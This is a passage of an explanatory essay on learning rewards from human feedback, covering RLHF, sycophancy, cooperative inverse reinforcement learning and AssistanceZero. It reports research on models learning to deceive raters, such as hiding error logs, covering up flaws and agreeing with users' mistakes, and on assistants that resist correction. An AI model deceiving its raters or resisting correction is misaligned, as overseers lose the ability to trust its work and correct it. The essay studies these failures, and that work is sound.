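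The correct gap is 1.39 in favor of the working program, so the estimate is off by 2.23. The human model is badly wrong about this pair, with a KL divergence of 0.58. But if only one comparison in a hundred involves a hidden flaw and the model is right about the rest, the average divergence is 0.006. A developer who looked only at the average would think the human model was excellent. The lower average does not tighten the bound, because c for this reward gap also falls by a factor of 100.

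Training on the distorted reward makes the model more likely to write the flawed program. At the theoretical optimum of the RLHF objective, a reward gap of 0.85 multiplies the odds of writing the flawed program rather than the working one by exp(0.85/λ), where λ is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. This factor is 2.3 when λ = 1 and about 4,800 when λ = 0.1.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models raters who see only part of what an AI did, form a belief about the rest, and choose in a Boltzmann-rational way given that belief. Standard RLHF treats their choices as if these beliefs were always correct. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, RLHF must produce a policy that makes its work look better than it is, wastes effort on making a good impression, or does both. For example, an AI that installs software could make its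 work look better by hiding error messages from its log. Even a learning algorithm with an exact model of what the raters can see may be unable to recover their reward function, though in some cases it can.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Their evaluators had only a few minutes to judge answers to reading questions and programming tasks. After RLHF, the model was no better at the tasks, but the evaluators accepted its wrong answers more often.

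### Raters who prefer agreement, and raters who disagree

Raters can also see a flaw and reward it anyway. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyzed chatbots that endorse a user's false belief. They prove that, when the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters correctly, the learned reward favors agreement on average exactly when the average log-odds of choosing an agreeing answer over a correcting one are positive. For example, if raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs but only 1% of the time in a tenth, agreeing answers win most comparisons, but the average log-odds are about −0.09, so the reward favors correction on average.

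Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above a correction. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken view, such as a wrong answer that the user thinks may be right. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with the reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then had a chatbot write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the chatbot more sycophantic on the prompts where agreeing answers had the higher average score, and less sycophantic on the rest.

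This is good evidence that a biased reward changes behavior in the direction of the bias, but weaker evidence about the source of the bias, because the experiment scored answers with already trained reward models and did not examine the raters whose judgments trained them. Shapira and colleagues cite Sharma and colleagues, who found that people tend to prefer answers that match the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness.

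Disagreement among raters causes a different problem. A 70% majority gives a reward gap of 0.85 whether the other 30% noticed a flaw, have different tastes or were guessing. Raheja and Pochhi report that developers need rankings of at least three answers to identify the mix of preferences among raters. Suppose half the raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. No rater puts B first, but only the full rankings show this. Every pair splits evenly, just as it would if everyone chose at random, so the Bradley–Terry model gives all three answers the same reward.

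### Correcting for bias

Horter and colleagues' method, which lowers β for judgments that look biased, can reverse the effect of the bias as well as weaken it. The AI judge sees which answer the rater chose, so it can assign a low β to biased choices and a high β to correct ones. If the low β is less than a third of the high β, the correct minority outweighs the three-to-one biased majority in their training data, and the correct answer gets the higher reward.

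They tested this on two collections of questions that elicit cognitive biases, one with 205 questions and the other with 30,000 test cases. Models trained this way chose the unbiased answer more often than models trained with a fixed β, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. However, the researchers generated the biased choices themselves, so the experiment does not show how well the method works with real raters. The judge's verdicts also tended to be backwards for some types of bias, and the researchers used 20 labeled examples of each type to decide when to reverse them. For the two programs, the judge would have to find the hidden failure before it could tell which raters to trust.

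Anca Dragan co-wrote three papers that together give a fair picture of her position. Chan and colleagues recommend that researchers stop assuming that people are rational, Hong and colleagues conclude that better human models are worth the effort, and Lang and colleagues warn against applying RLHF blindly when raters see only part of what an AI does. None of them recommends giving up on learning rewards from people.

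## Whether cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is less exposed than RLHF

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) treats learning what a person wants as a game in which the person and an AI are on the same side. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed it as a formal definition of the problem of aligning AI with human values. Stuart Russell, a co-author, has since argued that such games, also called assistance games, could form the core of a solution for controlling superintelligent AI.

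At the start of the cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game, the person learns the parameters θ of a reward function, while the AI has only a probability distribution over θ. At every step both players act, see what the other did and receive the same reward, which depends on θ. The AI should help the person get what they want rather than adopt their wants as its own. For example, if it learns that someone wants coffee, it should bring them coffee.

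A solution to the game is a pair of policies, one for each player. The AI's policy can depend on the past only through its current belief about θ, which the AI updates by Bayes' rule. The human model enters CIRL through the likelihood in that rule, which comes from π_H, the person's assumed policy. The AI plays a best response to π_H, meaning the policy that earns the most reward if the person follows π_H. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that ordinary IRL is the best response to one particular π_H, in which the person does the task as well as possible and ignores the AI.

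People who know that an AI is learning from them have a reason to act differently. Suppose someone values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, with θ = 0.49. The person makes two items, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A literal human, who just pursues the reward, makes two staples, worth 1.02, and the robot then makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. A pedagogic human, who also acts to teach the robot, makes one of each, worth 1.00. The robot infers that the person values both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. In the optimal solution, people make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55).

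The original solution method computes the person's and the robot's policies together, so it is optimal only if the person always picks the best action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote that programming both players this way is "clearly infeasible in reality". *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) relaxed the requirement with a method that works for anyone whose choices depend in a known way on the long-run value of each action, given how the robot will respond. This includes Boltzmann-rational people and many others. But the designer still has to supply the rule that links values to choices, and the robot's policy is optimal only for people who follow it.

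### The case for assistance games

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue for assistance games over RLHF in *AssistanceZero*. In RLHF, a model earns reward when raters like its answer, so it can gain reward by deceiving them. Raters also usually compare single answers, which gives a chatbot little reason to ask what the user meant. In an assistance game, the AI is uncertain about the goal, so it can earn reward by asking a question that makes its later actions more useful. Deceiving the person earns it nothing because its score depends on the true reward, not on approval.

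The argument about deception is correct inside a simulator, because the programmers choose θ and can score the AI against it whatever the simulated person believes. With a real person, nobody can give the AI θ, so it has to use the human model to infer θ from what the person does, then pursue what it inferred. If the model wrongly treats approval as a sign of satisfaction, the AI will still pursue approval.

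An early objection to CIRL shows how this can happen. An AI builds houses for a client and can either leave flaws visible or cover them up. If it leaves them visible, 80% of the houses are flawless. The client approves those, and each is worth 10 to them, while a rejected house is worth 0. The AI thinks the client is equally likely to hate cover-ups or to like them. An approved house with covered-up flaws is worth -100 to a client who hates cover-ups and 11 to one who likes them.

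The original version of CIRL assumes that the client plays optimally, so a client who hates cover-ups would reject every house with covered-up flaws. Covering up flaws therefore looks like a safe experiment to the AI. The first house is worth 5.5 on average instead of 8, but the client's reaction reveals whether they like cover-ups, which raises the average for later houses from 8 to 9.5. With three or more houses to build, the experiment increases the expected total. A real client who cannot see the flaws approves the house, and the AI concludes that they like cover-ups. It then covers up flaws in every house and loses 100 each time.

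Supporters also expect an uncertain AI to let people switch it off, since a person who tries to do so probably has a good reason. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* examines three assumptions behind this expectation: the person and the AI play only once, the person is rational, and giving feedback takes no time or effort. Small changes to these assumptions can produce an AI that resists correction.

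### What uncertainty about the reward can correct

Rohin Shah argues in *Future directions for ambitious value learning* that uncertainty about the reward does not solve the problem of a wrong human model. Once the AI has updated on all the information it could ever get, it maximizes the average of the reward functions it still considers possible. That average is itself a single reward function, and it can be wrong if the human model was wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had proved a version of the averaging step, showing that once the robot can learn nothing more, its best policy is to maximize reward for the average θ in its belief.

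Shah adds that most researchers don't regard uncertainty as a solution to this problem, though it helps in other ways. Dragan (2024), a co-inventor of CIRL, gives an example in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*. If users happened to like answers with emojis, an AI that considered several explanations would not conclude that they wanted emojis everywhere. But she concedes that this does not deal with human error: "If your feedback is systematically biased you'll infer very bad, wrong things anyways".

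The flawed program from the previous section, which 70% of raters preferred because they could not see that it failed on some inputs, shows how confident such an AI can become. Suppose that an assistant writes programs of this kind for one user. It thinks it equally likely that the user likes them or dislikes them. Its human model says that someone who likes them approves 80% of the time and someone who dislikes them approves 20% of the time. The user would dislike them, but reads the code without testing it and approves seven out of ten. The odds that the user likes flawed programs are then

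(0.8/0.2)⁷ × (0.2/0.8)³ = 4⁷/4³ = 256 to 1

The assistant is now 99.6% sure of the wrong answer. After 70 approvals out of 100, the odds would be 4⁴⁰ to 1, or about 10²⁴ to 1.

The assistant also loses its reason to ask. Suppose delivering the kind of program the user wants has a value of 1 and delivering the other kind has a value of 0. A question that revealed which kind the user wants would raise the expected value by 0.5 at even odds, but by only 1/257, or about 0.004, at 256 to 1. If interrupting the user reduces the value by 0.01, the assistant will not ask at those longer odds.

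With a better human model, CIRL would do well here. If the assistant knew that people who cannot see a flaw approve 70% of the time regardless of what they want, it would learn nothing from their approvals. It would stay at even odds about what the user wants and have a strong reason to ask, or to run some tests in front of the user, a step that standard RLHF lacks.

A designer who doubts the human model can also make the AI uncertain about that model. Rachel Freedman, an AI safety researcher, accepts that a wrong human model seriously threatens CIRL, as it does other ways of learning rewards. She leans toward systems that can tolerate a wrong model, possibly by using several, rather than trying to perfect one. Suppose the assistant gives a 10% probability to the model in which everyone approves 70% of the time. After seven approvals in ten, it gives a 12% chance that the user dislikes flawed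 programs, instead of 0.4%, which is high enough to make asking worthwhile. After 70 approvals in 100, the chance rises to 39%, because the data increasingly favor the model in which approval carries no information about what the user likes.

This remedy works because the correct model was among those the assistant considered. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, so a designer cannot determine from behavior alone which models to include or how much initial weight to give each.

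### People who may or may not be teaching

CIRL needs a more detailed model of human behavior than RLHF does. A reward model for RLHF needs a rule for how people choose between two answers, while CIRL needs a rule for how people act over many steps with an AI that is responding to them, including whether they are trying to teach it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for methods like RLHF, points out that an efficient solution to a CIRL game could have the user transmit the reward parameters to the AI at the start. The formal game can therefore leave out a large part of the practical problem, which is finding a way for people to communicate what they want.

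*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) examines what happens when an AI is wrong about whether a person is teaching it. In one example, a robot has to infer whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal human takes the grass or the pavement equally often, while a pedagogic human always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. A robot that starts at even odds sees someone take the pavement. It then puts the chance that grass is allowed at one in three if it assumes a literal human, but at zero if it assumes a pedagogic one, which is far too strong a conclusion if the person was just walking.

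They proved that this kind of mistake is worse than the opposite one in any game where both players receive the same payoff. Let H₀ be the literal human and R₀ the robot that responds best to them. Let H₁ be the pedagogic human, who does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does, and R₁ the robot that responds best to H₁. Writing U for the payoff,

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The first inequality holds because R₁ is the best response to H₁, the second because H₁ does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does, and the third because R₀ is the best response to H₀. A robot that assumes the human is teaching therefore does best when that assumption is right and worst when it is wrong.

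The proof assumes that people match one of the two models exactly. To see what happens when they don't, Milli and Dragan used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved around a grid toward a goal worth 10 points. Tiles of three colors could each be safe or carry a 2-point penalty, which gives eight possible reward functions. In one condition, people were asked only to earn points for themselves. In the other, they knew that a learner would watch their route and that they would receive the learner's points as a bonus.

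The robot that assumed literal behavior inferred the reward more accurately in both conditions. Its lead among people who were trying to teach was not statistically significant, but the theory had predicted a clear win for the robot that assumed pedagogic behavior, which did win in simulations. The pedagogic model was a credible one, since it came from cognitive science and its settings had been chosen to match these same demonstrations.

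Part of the explanation is that people vary. The pedagogic model described only 70% of the people asked to teach better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the accuracy of the robot that assumed teaching fell to 90%, while the accuracy of the robot that assumed literal behavior hardly changed. This drop was too small to explain the result with real people, so real people must also have departed from the pedagogic model in ways nobody had identified.

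Giving the robot a mixed model, which predicted people's moves much better, did not improve its inferences. Bayes' rule shows why this can happen. For a model m, a behavior x and a prior p(θ),

ln m(x | θ) = ln m(θ | x) + ln m(x) − ln p(θ)

The left side measures how well the model predicts the behavior of a person whose reward is known. The first term on the right measures how well it infers the reward from the behavior, and the second measures how well it predicts behavior in general. A model can therefore predict better by improving the second term, while its inferences stay the same or get worse. Milli and Dragan use a small numerical example to prove that a better predictor can be worse at inferring the reward. The example is a little artificial, since the better predictor matches the observed behavior exactly and does worse at inference only because the prior is wrong, but the decomposition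 does not depend on that.

Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar fragility when a person directs a robot to choose among several options and is still learning which is best. The person can use their choices as a code for what they have seen so far. The pair can learn as well as possible if the robot interprets the code as intended, but the results can be arbitrarily bad if it assumes a different code.

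### AssistanceZero

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in toy settings, with around ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues built one in the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A player builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant cannot see, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks. The player and the assistant both gain a point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose a point for each incorrect one. Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, trains a neural network to predict the blueprint and the player's next actions, then searches through possible futures to choose the assistant's move.

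The researchers needed a simulated player to train against, so they compared eight. Two learned to build houses by maximizing reward. Three imitated recordings of five people playing 18 sessions. An experienced player helped in half of those sessions. The last three combined imitation with planning. The table shows both reward-maximizing players and the best predictor from each of the other two groups.

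| Simulated player | Prediction error on people building alone | Share of the house built in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximizing, approximately Boltzmann-rational | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward-maximizing, with planning | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The approximately Boltzmann-rational player was the worst predictor of the eight. The imitator predicted single moves best, but its small errors accumulated and it built only about half as much as real people. Laidlaw and colleagues chose imitation with planning. It predicted slightly less well than the imitator, but it built at a human pace and produced assistants that also worked with the other simulated players.

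With this player, the AssistanceZero assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the player's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built about 3% and cut them by only four. AssistanceZero had an advantage because it had trained with the same simulated player, so the test with real people is more informative. Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. Several liked that it learned from corrections. When a player removed one or two misplaced blocks, it removed the others.

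These results are good evidence that assistance games can produce useful assistants in a complex setting, and that a human model built from a few hours of play can be accurate enough for that. They are weak evidence that such assistants withstand human error better than assistants trained with RLHF. The imitating assistant corresponds only to the first stage of RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues left out the later stages because raters would struggle to judge single moves, such as a step to the left. The players also had the blueprint in front of them, so they knew exactly what they wanted, could see whether each block was right, and had no reason to approve a bad wall.

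### Assistance games for language models

Laidlaw and colleagues hope that assistance games can replace RLHF in training language models. They propose treating the messages in a chat as the moves of the game and drawing the possible goals from a large collection of written task descriptions. One language model, perhaps trained on real chats, would play the user. Another would read the task description and judge whether the assistant completed the task. An assistant that fooled the simulated user would still get a low score from the judge. For programming, the goal could be a set of tests, some hidden from the user.

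Hidden tests would catch the program that silently fails, a real improvement on raters who only read the code. But most of that improvement comes from the tests, which developers can use as a source of reward without an assistance game. The game itself gives the assistant a reason to find out what the user wants over several messages. For tasks without tests, the judge's assessment of success replaces the raters' approval, and any systematic error in it becomes part of the training target. Once real people use the assistant, it must again infer their goals from what they write, using habits it learned with a simulated user.

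Work on clarifying questions shows how much an assistant's behavior depends on that simulated user. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025), an assistant receives an ambiguous question and can answer it, cover several interpretations or ask what the user meant. Asking is worthwhile when it raises expected accuracy by more than the penalty for asking. Suppose that one interpretation has a 60% chance of being right and another 40%. If users always clarify correctly, asking raises accuracy from 60% to 100%, so it is worthwhile at any penalty below 0.4. If they misunderstand the assistant's question one time in five, asking raises accuracy to only 80%, and the penalty must be below 0.2. An assistant trained with a simulated user who always clarifies correctly would ask real users too often and trust their replies too much.

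*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies assistance games to language-model agents. Its method represents what users want in ordinary language and chooses questions by how much their answers would improve the result. The resulting assistance is optimal for the assumed user, and the paper acknowledges that this model of the user "needs to be reasonably realistic" to help actual users.

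Language models make it easier to describe human weaknesses that a formula would leave out. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) includes instructions for a simulated user who gives vague requests, makes occasional mistakes and, if they know little about the task, might not notice incorrect statements. That last instruction describes the user who approves flawed programs, but it doesn't specify how often such a user misses an error, so the rate depends on the language model playing the part. In the earlier example, the difference between a 20% and a 70% approval rate for a dissatisfied user was enough to make the assistant almost certain of the wrong goal.
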